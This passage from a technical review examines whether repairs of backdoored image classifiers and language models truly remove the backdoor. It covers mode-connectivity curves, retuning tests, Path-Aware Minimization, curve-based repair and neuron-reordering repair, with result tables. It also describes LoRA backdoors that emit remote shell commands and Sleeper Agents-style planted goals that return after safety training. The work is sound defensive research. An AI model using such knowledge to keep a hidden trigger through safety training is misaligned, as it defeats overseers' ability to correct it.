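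The curves show where the backdoor stops working, but they do not establish that a barrier separates the two models. The claim that repaired models share a basin also needs rewording, because a basin is a region of low loss and repaired models have high backdoor loss. They share a plateau on which the trigger has no effect. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use a definition that suits this case better. For data that a model is supposed to have forgotten, they count a drop in loss along the path as a barrier. By that definition, no barrier separates Min and colleagues' repaired models, because the backdoor did not return anywhere between them.

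### Retuning a repaired model

Models on this plateau all have low attack success, but they can differ greatly in how easily the backdoor comes back. Min and colleagues measured this with a retuning test, in which they briefly trained each repaired model on a small dataset containing a few triggered images with the planted label. On CIFAR-10, they trained for five epochs on 1,000 images. The number of triggered images depended on the attack: 5 for BadNets, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA (whose invisible trigger varies from image to image), and 2 for the label-consistent attack (which originally puts the trigger only on images already in the target class).

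The numbers are this small because ten BadNets images were enough to make even a model that had never been backdoored start responding to the trigger. The test could then no longer distinguish a backdoor that had survived from a new one.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data. The second column gives the average rate across the four attacks before retuning, and the remaining columns give the rate for each attack after retuning. ANP removes suspicious neurons, FST is a fine-tuning method, and BTI reconstructs the trigger from the model and trains the model to ignore it.

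| Model | Average before | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Label-consistent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| Repaired with BTI | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

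After retuning, attack success recovered by an average of about 82% in models repaired with ANP and 85% in models repaired with FST, two of the leading defences. The never-backdoored model learned almost nothing from the same few images, so the repaired models must have kept something that made relearning fast. Attack success did not recover in every case. For example, when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, the Blended attack succeeded just 0.8% of the time on an ANP-repaired model after retuning.

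Retuning requires access to the weights, so Min and colleagues also built an attack that works through the input. They trained a small network to add a faint perturbation to each image so that the repaired model would respond like its retuned copy. The perturbation raised attack success on triggered images by 66 percentage points on average, and clean images were mostly unaffected. The attack also failed on models that had never had a backdoor, which suggests that it exploits something left over from the original backdoor. But an earlier version had fooled those models too, and the team fixed this by penalising perturbations that worked on the model repaired with the real trigger. The attack's failure on clean models is therefore partly a result of how they trained it.

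### Repair with the real trigger

The last row of the table shows what Min and colleagues call exact purification, a reference case that a real defender can't normally reproduce. They put the attacker's actual trigger on 10% of the clean fine-tuning images, kept the correct labels, and trained for 20 epochs.

Halfway along the line from this repaired model back to the backdoored one, attack success was still no higher than about 2%, while for the other repaired models it had risen above 20%. The backdoor returned only when the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Min and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary repairs stop too early, while still close to the backdoored model, and that exact purification moves much further away.

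Their curves plot fractions of a line, though, and the lines can differ in length. Suppose that in the toy classifier one repair lowers v from 5 to −1 and another lowers it to −10. Neither repaired model responds to the trigger. On the way back to the backdoored model, the backdoor returns when v reaches 2, which is halfway for the first repair and 80% of the way for the second. This point is 3 units from the backdoored model in both cases, but the second repair went further past it. The same curves would appear if both repairs moved equally far but one took a direction in which the backdoor fails sooner.

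Distance along the line also can't fully explain retuning. A toy classifier that never had a backdoor has v = 0, so it would need a smaller change to respond to the trigger than either repaired model. But real clean networks resisted retuning much better than most repaired ones, probably because a clean network must first learn to detect the trigger, while a repaired network still has neurons that detect it and only needs to reconnect them to the output. Exact purification may weaken this detection as well as its effect on the output. Min and colleagues' curves can't show whether it does, because they record only whether the backdoor works.

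### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues turned their explanation into a repair method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), that tries to imitate exact purification without the real trigger. It first uses BTI to reconstruct a trigger from the backdoored model. It then trains on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. Starting from W = W₀, each step goes as follows:

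1. Draw a batch of images.
2. Find the direction from the current model W back to the backdoored model W₀.
3. Move a distance ρ in that direction to get a temporary model, W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/|W₀ − W|.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at W̃ instead of at W.
5. Apply it to the current model: W ← W − η∇L(W̃), where η is the learning rate.

(On the very first step W and W₀ coincide and there is no direction between them, so that step has to be an ordinary one.)

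The temporary model is closer to the backdoored one, so the backdoor is usually stronger in it and the gradient against the backdoor is larger. In the toy classifier, the gradient on v from a correctly labelled triggered input equals the predicted probability of the target class. At v = −1 that probability is 5%, so ordinary training barely changes v. PAM takes the gradient three units closer to the backdoored model, at v = 2, where the probability is 50% and the gradient is therefore about ten times as large. Training slows down only once the temporary model, at distance ρ, has also lost the backdoor, which leaves the final model with a margin.

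On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, PAM reduced average attack success from 99% to 2.24%, and retuning raised it only to 4.55%. After exact purification, retuning raised attack success from 1.34% to 2.22%. PAM reduced clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. The results were similar for two other architectures but weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On that dataset, retuning raised attack success from 1.6% to 7.5%, and the repair reduced clean accuracy by about five points.

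The best evidence that going further along the line helps comes from varying the step size ρ. On the Blended backdoor, attack success after retuning was 33% at ρ = 0.1, 10% at 0.3, 2.7% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.9, while clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Backdoor error along the line to the backdoored model also rose with ρ. A larger step also changes the training gradients in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of distance, but the trend is what the explanation predicts.

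Min and colleagues also used reconstructed triggers with SAM, which steps towards the worst nearby loss, whereas PAM steps towards the backdoored model. After retuning, attack success was at least 92% on all four backdoors. This suggests the direction of PAM's step matters, although the two methods weren't equally effective before retuning, when the Blended attack still had a 42% success rate with the SAM version.

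Choosing ρ is harder in practice than in these experiments. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender doesn't know which attack was used on a model. They recommend choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set threshold, such as 92%.

### When the reconstructed trigger is wrong

PAM can only train against the trigger that BTI finds. Zhu and colleagues, who analysed backdoor removal as a form of catastrophic forgetting, retested PAM on ten attacks with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time after repair and 45.2% after retuning. One attack, a variant of Blended designed to evade defences, still succeeded 55% of the time after repair, before any retuning. Zhu and colleagues argue that BTI reconstructs triggers poorly when the features behind the backdoor overlap with those the model uses for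 ordinary images.

That explanation doesn't account for every result in their table. PAM reduced the BadNets backdoor's success rate to 0%, but retuning raised it to 58%, compared with 3.9% in Min and colleagues' experiments. For Blended, the rate after retuning was 20%, compared with 2.7%. Both are simple triggers, and PAM had originally done well on them. The two teams' backdoored models differed in clean accuracy by about four points, so they were evidently trained with different settings, and PAM's protection seems to depend on such settings.

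In the retest, correctly labelled images with the real trigger were a great advantage for repair, but they didn't guarantee that a backdoor would stay away. Repair with these images lowered average attack success to 0.4%, and retuning raised it to 10%. Eight of the ten backdoors stayed below 3%, but Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection on the image, returned to 71%, and one with an invisible, image-specific trigger returned to 26%.

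Zhu and colleagues' own method generates altered images that counteract the backdoor as directly as possible. Its better version averaged 3.9% before retuning and 12.5% after, close to repair with the real trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 90% to 84%.

### Retuning language models

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a similar test on backdoors in adapters, the small corrections that LoRA trains. The backdoors made Qwen and other models produce malicious output, such as remote shell commands. Fu and Gao repaired an adapter by finding the direction in which the trigger most changed each module's output and deleting that direction from the adapter's weights. Attack success on their standard benchmark fell from 60% to zero.

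One epoch of training on five poisoned examples then brought it to 100%. The base model without the adapter was still at 0% after one epoch, which looks like Min and colleagues' contrast between repaired and clean models. But after a second epoch, the base model also reached 100%. Retuning can therefore reveal a retained backdoor only in the short window before a clean model also learns the behaviour.

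Repair by deletion can't make a model with an adapter more resistant than its base model, because deleting the whole adapter gives back the base model, which learns the backdoor in two epochs. When Fu and Gao repeated their deletion up to six times, attack success after one epoch of retuning fell to 0%, but after two epochs it was still 100%. With a harmless adapter, attack success after two epochs was 42%, lower than for the base model alone. Any resistance beyond that of a clean base model therefore comes from something the model has learned.

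*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a comparable result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After repair by pruning, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high attack success. Attack success rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. But the comparison doesn't include a model that was never backdoored, so it shows which repair is more resistant, but not how close either comes to removing the backdoor completely.

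### Distance and direction

If moving a repaired model further from the backdoored one makes it safer, overall distance in weight space should predict how well it resists relearning. The evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget particular training data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers whose accuracy on the forgotten images had dropped to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other images restored that accuracy to nearly 100%, while a model trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%. Distance from the original model and linear connectivity with it both predicted how well an unlearned model resisted relearning.

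Distance was a much weaker guide in language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights. The rank correlation between distance moved and knowledge regained was −0.36, where −1 would mean that the models that moved furthest always regained least. Among the larger models it was −0.17. Knowledge regained correlated more strongly, at −0.78, with a measure of whether the changes fell on weights that mattered more for the forgotten material than for everything else.

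Their reason is close to the gradient explanation of why backdoors survive. Further training on other data barely changes weights that only the forgotten material uses, so an edit to those weights lasts. The same effect could protect a repair from clean fine-tuning. Retuning on triggered examples removes this protection, which may be why so few examples are enough.

Fu and Gao separated direction from distance more cleanly. They took the harmless adapter that resisted retuning and randomly rotated the directions of its effect on each module's output, which left the overall size of the weight change and every singular value the same. Attack success after two epochs of retuning rose from 42% to 100%, so the resistance had depended entirely on direction. Moving further from the backdoored model therefore helps against a backdoor only in directions that matter to the trigger. Min and colleagues'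 line runs in one such direction, because they chose its far end by repairing the backdoor.

### Language models with planted goals

The nearest language-model equivalent of Min and colleagues' curves also comes from unlearning. Cheng and Amiri tested models whose weights lay on the straight line between an original language model and a version that had unlearned a set of books or news articles. Along that line, performance changed much less on the material to be kept than on the material to be forgotten. Forgetting was uneven, since a model could behave much like the original until its weights had moved past some threshold.

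The models also stopped repeating the text word for word before they lost the ability to answer questions about it. If backdoors behave the same way, a score that counts one exact planted sentence would fall before the underlying behaviour disappeared, as happened in the Llama-2 repair that changed only the wording of the refusals.

Literature searches found no measurement of connectivity between a language model with a planted hidden goal, such as those in *Sleeper Agents*, and its safety-trained descendant. This would not be hard to measure on the open Llama replications, since both models share a neuron order and the trigger is known. The versions trained to talk like a pirate would be the most informative, because their triggered behaviour stopped after that training and returned after training on normal speech. If moving the pirate-trained weights a short way towards the backdoored weights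 restored attack success, the pirate training probably stopped just past the edge of the backdoor's region. If attack success stayed low for most of the way, the backdoor's return would be hard to explain by distance.

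## Whether a curved path between two models removes the backdoor

Mode connectivity repair (MCR), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2020, fits a path between two models and then takes the repaired model from a point along it. Min and colleagues instead repaired models first and drew lines to them afterwards. Many later defences use MCR as a baseline.

### The procedure

The defender needs two models with the same architecture and a small set of clean images. Both models may be backdoored. A defender who has only one can fine-tune a copy on clean images and use the copy as the second. The repair then goes as follows:

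1. Fix the two models as the ends, A and B, of the quadratic Bézier curve described earlier, which a third set of weights C bends.
2. Train C on the clean images for 100 epochs, drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step.
3. Keep one network from the curve, such as the one at t = 0.1.

At t = 0.1 the weights are 81% A, 18% C and 1% B, so the repaired network is still mostly the backdoored model A. Staying near an end protects clean accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues joined two untampered VGG networks in this way, accuracy was usually lowest near the midpoint, t = 0.5. Even there, it fell by at most 5 percentage points when the curve was fitted on 2,500 images, and by at most 10 when it was fitted on 1,000.

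### Why a point so close to A can lose the backdoor

We can extend the toy classifier from the discussion of gradients to suggest an answer. Its backdoor had strength v = 5, which gave the planted class a probability of 95% on a typical triggered input. Suppose that in a deeper network this strength is the product of sixteen weights, one in each layer, along a chain of neurons that only the trigger activates. Model B, from a separate training run, has an equally strong backdoor that uses a different chain.

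Clean images produce no gradient on either chain, so training on them leaves C's weights on both chains unchanged. If C starts halfway between A and B, as it usually does, the curve for those weights is the straight line from A to B. At t = 0.1, each weight in A's chain has 90% of its original value. The strength of A's backdoor is then 5 × 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.93, and B's chain adds almost nothing. The score on the typical triggered input falls from 3 to −1.07, and the probability of the planted class to about 25%.

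Mixing weakens the ordinary features in the same way, but training C can restore them because clean images produce gradients on those features. Nothing in the clean data restores the backdoor, so it fades.

Now let B be a fine-tuned copy of A. Both backdoors run through the same chain, so the backdoor has a strength of 5 in every mixture of the two models and works along the whole curve. The toy model therefore predicts that the repair depends on where the second endpoint came from. Real networks are more complicated, because many have normalisation layers, which rescale signals and would undo some of the fading, and a real backdoor may share weights with ordinary features.

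### The results in 2020

Zhao and colleagues trained each pair of backdoored networks on the same poisoned data and compared the path with fine-tuning on the same clean images. The table gives percentages for attacks with a single target class.

| Data and network | Clean images | Path: clean accuracy | Path: attack success | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
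| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88 | 1.1 | 84 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63 | 2.5 | 46 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77 | 2.3 | 83 | 20 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89 | 4.3 | 89 | 63 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 50 | 82 | 16 | 76 | 60 |
| SVHN, VGG | 250 | 87 | 9 | 89 | 30 |

The path's advantage over fine-tuning varied by model and dataset. For the VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning already removed the backdoor, and the path's only advantage was higher clean accuracy. The path helped more on SVHN, where it removed most of a backdoor that fine-tuning left in place and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the path reduced attack success further than fine-tuning did but lowered accuracy by six points.

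Networks away from the ends of the path also classified triggered images correctly about as often as clean ones, so the repair didn't merely replace the planted label with another wrong one. The method still worked when 30% of one model's training data was poisoned and 10% of the other's.

The reported networks came from t = 0.1 on the curve for the VGG on CIFAR-10, t = 0.2 for both ResNets, and t = 0.7 for the VGG on SVHN. A defender without the trigger can measure clean accuracy at each point but not attack success. This hardly mattered for the VGG on CIFAR-10, because attack success was low on most of the curve between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9.

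The choice of t, the position along the curve, mattered more against an attacker who expected the repair. Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained both end models and the curve between them on poisoned data until the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time all along the curve, then released only the two end models. A defender who fitted a new curve on clean images could still repair most networks between t = 0.25 and 0.75, but choosing t = 0.1 would have been risky. With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.27 had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success. Fine-tuning gave 88% and 4.1%, so the curve had lost most of its advantage over fine-tuning.

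In this experiment, the backdoor worked along one curve between the two models and mostly failed along another. No barrier in backdoor loss between the models forced the backdoor to disappear. Which curve training found depended on the data used to fit it.

### Random noise and input gradients

Zhao and colleagues offered one piece of evidence about why the path works by showing that random changes to the weights don't have the same effect. They made 1,000 noisy versions of a backdoored network, and these had low clean accuracy and high attack success. On CIFAR-10, noisy versions of one VGG averaged 21% clean accuracy and 97% attack success.

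This shows that a repaired network is hard to find by chance, but the noise was very large. Its standard deviation for each weight equalled the difference between the two end models at that weight, so a typical noisy network was about as far from A as B was. A point at t = 0.1 on a straight path would be only a tenth as far from A, though the bend in the curve adds to that distance. The high attack success may also be partly an artefact, because a network damaged enough to classify most images as class 1 would score high whether or not it still detected the trigger. Noise of the same size as the repair would have been a fairer comparison.

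For their second piece of evidence, Zhao and colleagues compared input gradients, which describe how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. For each image, they measured how closely the gradient's direction in a network on the path matched its direction in the end models. The match was closer for clean images than for triggered ones. They took this to mean that networks on the path process clean images much as the end models do, but process triggered images differently.

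That is a reasonable description of a repaired network, but it doesn't explain the repair. Once a network stops responding to the trigger, its input gradients on triggered images should change, regardless of what caused the repair. The supporting argument also assumes that the loss on a given image is constant along the path. This is roughly true for clean images, but the backdoor loss rises sharply along a successful path.

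### When both ends are the same model

Every backdoor in the 2020 experiments used the simple corner patch. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested the repair on six attacks, using a small WideResNet and 5% of the clean training data. They set both ends of the curve to the same backdoored model and took the network at t = 0.3. They then repeated the test with a fine-tuned copy at one end.

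When A and B are identical, the curve formula simplifies to

φ(t) = A + 2t(1 − t)(C − A).

This is a straight line from A halfway to C and back. The network at t = 0.3 is 58% A and 42% C. There is no second model to connect, and the procedure amounts to an unusual kind of fine-tuning that trains C to reduce the clean loss of random mixtures of A and C.

The table gives attack success in percent after each repair. Before repair, it was at least 95% for every attack. Trojan uses a small square computed from the network's weights as its trigger, Blend mixes a random pattern into the whole image, and SIG adds a wave pattern. The last column is the team's own method.

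| Attack | Fine-tuning | Path, both ends the same | Path, one end fine-tuned | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.2 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Trojan | 71.8 | 41.3 | 53.3 | 19.6 |
| Blend | 36.6 | 64.3 | 70.7 | 4.0 |
| Label-consistent | 75.1 | 33.0 | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| SIG | 9.2 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Refool | 14.4 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Average | 37.4 | 25.6 | 31.8 | 7.2 |

Replacing one end with a fine-tuned copy didn't help, and attack success was 1 to 12 points higher for every attack. This is unsurprising because the network at t = 0.3 takes only 9% of its weights from that end. On Blend, the defender would probably have done better to keep the fine-tuned copy than to join it to the backdoored model.

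When both ends were the same model, the path still beat fine-tuning on five of the six attacks. Training C on clean images can therefore remove some backdoors without a second model, which the toy model doesn't predict. Both methods worked better with more data. With 20% of the clean training set, the path removed all six backdoors nearly completely, while fine-tuning remained about 10 points worse. Li and colleagues suggest that triggers made of complicated noise interfere with training the path, but they did not test this.

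Their own method instead keeps the fine-tuned copy fixed as a "teacher" and trains the backdoored model on clean images to classify correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps. Each map sums the squared activations across a layer's channels at each position in the image. With the same clean data, the method lowered average attack success to 7.2% and had slightly higher clean accuracy than the path. However, the team set the strength of the matching term separately for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

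### Failures against other triggers

Peng, Yang and colleagues found much worse results in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025). They fitted curves for 200 epochs on 5% of the clean training data and took the network at t = 0.4. They describe the method as joining a backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself. *DECK* (2022), a paper on hardening models against backdoors, also tests this one-model version.

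The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. LF designs its trigger by analysing the frequencies in images, and Input-aware generates a different trigger for each image. Fine-pruning here removed only 1% of the network before 100 epochs of fine-tuning, so it is close to plain fine-tuning.

| Attack | ResNet, before repair | ResNet, path | ResNet, fine-pruning | VGG, path | Inception, path |
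|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 70.2 |
| Blended | 99.6 | 99.0 | 49.5 | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| LF | 98.0 | 97.3 | 59.1 | 1.0 | 22.2 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 92.1 | 16.3 | 81.8 | 62.7 |
| Input-aware | 90.2 | 95.5 | 35.2 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

On the ResNet, the path removed most of the BadNets backdoor but left the other four almost intact, while clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. Fine-pruning did better on all five. The results also depended heavily on the type of network. LF survived in the ResNet but almost disappeared in the VGG, whereas BadNets survived in the VGG. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even the BadNets backdoor worked 99.9% of the time after repair.

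Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of endpoints. They plotted backdoor loss around a network with an SSBA backdoor and found that this loss stayed low along the whole curve. In their account, the model and its fine-tuned copy share a basin, so a curve can connect them without leaving it. Their repair method, two-stage symmetry connectivity, replaces the copy with a version of the model whose neurons have been reordered.

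The backdoor could also survive because training didn't move the network far enough. When the ends nearly coincide, the gradient on C is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2t(1 − t), which averages one third. The network at t = 0.4 moves by only 48% of any change in C. Together, these reductions mean that at the start of training it moves about a sixth as far per step as it would under ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The team trained the curve at twice the learning rate used for fine-pruning and for twice as many epochs. By this rough estimate, that makes up much of the difference but not all of it.

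The results at other poisoning rates also point to clean training. Like the label-consistent attack, SIG puts triggers only on images of the target class. After path repair, the two attacks still succeeded 96% and 99.9% of the time when 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, but only 1.3% and 13% of the time when 10% were poisoned.

Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training images, so at the higher rate every image of the target class carried a trigger. The backdoored models had a clean accuracy of about 84%, roughly what one would expect if they failed on one class in ten. When the training then used clean images of that class, it had errors to correct. Lubana and colleagues saw much the same when every training image had a box. Networks that had more to relearn lost their shortcut.

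The repair also gave mixed results on image encoders, which turn images into features that other classifiers use. Peng and colleagues tested an encoder trained without labels on CIFAR-10. After path repair, attack success was 8% on one later task and 0.5% on traffic signs, but 66% on house numbers. In CLIP, attack success stayed above 96% on every task, although the curve was probably trained for only two epochs.

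### Path, clean training or separate endpoints

Zhao and colleagues got their main results with two separately trained networks and a simple patch as the trigger. The later failures occurred in comparisons that used one network, or a network and its own copy, and mostly harder triggers. Either change could explain the failures.

The two sets of results are most comparable for the patch backdoor in a VGG on CIFAR-10, repaired with 2,500 clean images. Attack success after repair was 1.1% in the 2020 study, which used a second trained network as the other end of the curve, and 55% in the 2025 study. This supports the idea that separate endpoints matter, but the studies also differed in VGG design, poisoning rate and the point used on the curve.

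In 2020, Zhao and colleagues also tried the one-model version on CIFAR-10. With 250 images, the trigger had stopped working by t = 0.25. But the fine-tuned copy at the other end of the path had also lost its backdoor, and it had higher clean accuracy than the network at t = 0.25. The defender could have just kept the copy, so this test gives little evidence that the path itself removes the backdoor.

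Clean training alone explains part of the effect, since a curve with the same model at both ends removed several backdoors. It doesn't easily explain the SVHN result, where the path removed most of a backdoor that survived fine-tuning on the same images. That difference is most likely due to the path having a different model at each end, but fine-tuning for longer or at a higher learning rate might have removed as much of the backdoor.

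A controlled experiment would change only the endpoint of the curve. It would start with networks A and B, trained from different random weights on the same poisoned data, and a fine-tuned copy of A that still has its backdoor. The experimenter would fit one curve from A back to A, one from A to the copy, and one from A to B, using the same clean images, learning rate and number of steps for each. The experimenter would also fine-tune A until it had moved as far from its original weights as the repaired network on the curve to B. The experiment would compare attack success at equal clean accuracy, for a patch trigger and at least one harder trigger such as Blended.

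If removing the backdoor depends on separate training, only the curve to B should remove the harder backdoor. If it depends on clean training, all three curves and the fine-tuned network should do about equally well once they have moved equally far. If fitting a whole path itself helps, even the curve from A back to A should do better than fine-tuning over the same distance.

Testing another curve, from A to a copy of B with its neurons reordered to match A's, would show why a separate endpoint helps remove the backdoor. If the backdoor survived on this curve but not on the original curve to B, the mismatch in neuron order would explain the removal. If it disappeared on both, the more likely cause would be a difference in what the two networks had learned.

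## Whether moving to another basin removes the backdoor

A curve between two separately trained models may remove a backdoor partly because their neurons are in different orders. Two repair methods create a loss barrier themselves, so they don't need a second trained model. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, from Lubana and colleagues, trains a network until a barrier separates it from its old weights. Two-stage symmetry connectivity, from Peng and colleagues, creates the barrier by reordering the neurons in a copy of the network.

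### Training until a barrier appears

Connectivity-based fine-tuning is meant for networks that rely on a planted cue, such as the box whose position gives away the class. It uses a small set of clean images and a set of images with the cue. If θ stands for the weights in training, θ_C for the original weights and K for the number of classes, it minimises

clean term + barrier term + (1/K) × invariance term.

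The clean term is the ordinary loss on the clean images. The barrier term is |1 − L|, where L is the loss of a random mixture of θ and θ_C on the images with the cue. It pushes the loss between the two networks up to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% on the correct label. Without a target, training could raise the loss forever. The invariance term penalises the squared distance between each class's average activations in the last hidden layer with and without the cue.

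On CIFAR-10 with the cue in 60% of the original training images, 20 epochs of this training gave a ResNet-18 that scored 74.1% without the box and 73.4% with the box in a random position. When the team swapped the photograph and kept the box, accuracy was 8.75%, slightly below chance. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy was 23.6% with the box in a random position and 83.4% with the photograph swapped. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100 with the cue in 90% of the images. The repaired network still followed the cue on 46% of swapped photographs.

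Lubana and colleagues also removed one term at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent when 70% of the training images had the cue.

| Data | Terms used | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, different photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all three | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | no barrier term | 75.9 | 90 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | no invariance term | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
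| CIFAR-100 | all three | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | no barrier term | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | no invariance term | 35.7 | 64.2 | 26 | 25.5 |
| Dominoes | all three | 71.5 | 70.0 | 59.2 | 12.1 |
| Dominoes | no barrier term | 77.4 | 94.2 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| Dominoes | no invariance term | 74.6 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 10.6 |

The barrier term was essential on CIFAR-100. Without it, the network relied on the cue about as much as after plain fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the invariance term alone removed most of the reliance. On Dominoes, the barrier term alone overcorrected, and accuracy with the correct cue fell to 28%. The network had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the right class, which also raises the loss on images with the cue.

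These results fit the conjecture that a barrier accompanies a change of mechanism, but they don't show that the barrier caused the change. The random mixtures come from the whole line between the two networks. Points next to the new network are about 60% as likely to be sampled as points in the middle, so the barrier term also trains the new network to do badly on images with the cue. That would discourage it from using the cue even if weight space had no basins. Applying the penalty only to the new network would separate the two effects.

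The comparison with plain fine-tuning is also uneven, because plain fine-tuning used only the 2,500 clean images. A defender who has images with the cue could move the box to random positions and train on the correct labels, but Lubana and colleagues did not test this.

The main obstacle to using the method against backdoors is that it needs such images, and a defender usually doesn't know the trigger. A defender who still has the poisoned training set could use that set without identifying the trigger, but most of its images are clean, so the barrier term would mainly raise clean loss between the two networks and wouldn't specifically target the backdoor.

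### Reordering the neurons of a copy

Peng and colleagues' method needs only clean images. Each round goes as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored model A and reorder the neurons in each layer so that their activations on clean images match A's as badly as possible. Call the result A′.
2. Fit a Bézier curve from A to A′ on the clean images for 200 epochs, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that network's neurons so that they match A's as well as possible.
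4. Fit a second curve, from A to the reordered network, for another 200 epochs, and again take the network at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune the result for five epochs at a very low learning rate, and use it as A in the next round.

The standard version runs three rounds. The second curve is there because the network from the first one classifies clean images poorly.

A layer with two neurons shows what the reordering does. One neuron responds to an ordinary feature x and the other to the trigger, written s here because t now marks the position on the curve. Their outgoing weights are −2 and 5, so the score of the planted class is −2x + 5s. A typical input from another class has x = 1, so it scores −2 without the trigger and 3 with it. These scores correspond to probabilities of 12% and 95%, as in the earlier toy classifier.

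| Network | Neuron 1, weights on (x, s) | Neuron 2, weights on (x, s) | Outgoing weights | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −2, 5 | −2 | 3 |
| A′, neurons swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 5, −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Average of A and A′ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A′ is a different point in weight space but computes the same function as A, including the backdoor. Averaging A and A′ produces a network that gives the planted class a probability of 82% on the clean input and 95% on the triggered one. Averaging therefore damages the ordinary behaviour without specifically removing the backdoor.

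Only training the curve on clean images can remove the backdoor. In the averaged network, both neurons respond to both x and s, so a change that corrects the output for x also affects the output for s. If training lowers both outgoing weights to −2, the clean input scores −2 again and the triggered input scores −4, a probability of 2%. In A, by contrast, clean data gave no gradient to the trigger neuron. Training might also find a correction that leaves the backdoor working, so the example shows only how the method could work.

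The chain of weights from the previous section suggests why one round may not be enough. Suppose the backdoor's strength of 5 is the product of four weights in successive layers, the copy's chain uses other neurons, and clean images give no gradient to either chain. At t = 0.4 on the first curve, each weight in A's chain has 60% of its original value. The second curve mixes 40% of this network with 60% of A, which raises each weight to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. The strength after one round is therefore 5 × 0.84⁴, or about 2.5, and it falls to 1.2 after two rounds and 0.6 after three. The probability that the typical triggered input gets the planted class is 62% after one round, 32% after two and 20% after three.

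Peng and colleagues saw a similar gradual decline when they repaired a CIFAR-10 network with an SSBA backdoor. Several backdoors planted with 10% of the training data needed fewer than three rounds of repair, but some planted with 1% needed all three.

### Results on image classifiers

The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, both in percent. Every method had 5% of the clean training data. SAU trains the network to resist artificial perturbations that stand in for the trigger. The durable backdoors are Pham and colleagues' backdoors, made to survive fine-tuning. Attackers poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 1% of the ImageNet-100 images.

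| Data and backdoor | Before repair | FT-SAM | SAU | Symmetry connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 92.6 / 88.7 | 92.2 / 3.5 | 89.3 / 1.7 | 89.2 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.7 / 99.6 | 93.0 / 29.6 | 90.7 / 7.7 | 90.1 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 93.3 / 98.3 | 92.6 / 57.2 | 91.5 / 1.5 | 90.0 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, durable BadNets | 90.8 / 93.5 | 92.2 / 60.0 | 91.3 / 0.6 | 91.0 / 1.1 |
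| ImageNet-100, BadNets | 84.6 / 99.9 | 83.9 / 24.1 | 72.8 / 0.3 | 78.1 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet-100, Blended | 84.9 / 98.0 | 83.9 / 82.0 | 69.2 / 0.5 | 75.9 / 6.4 |
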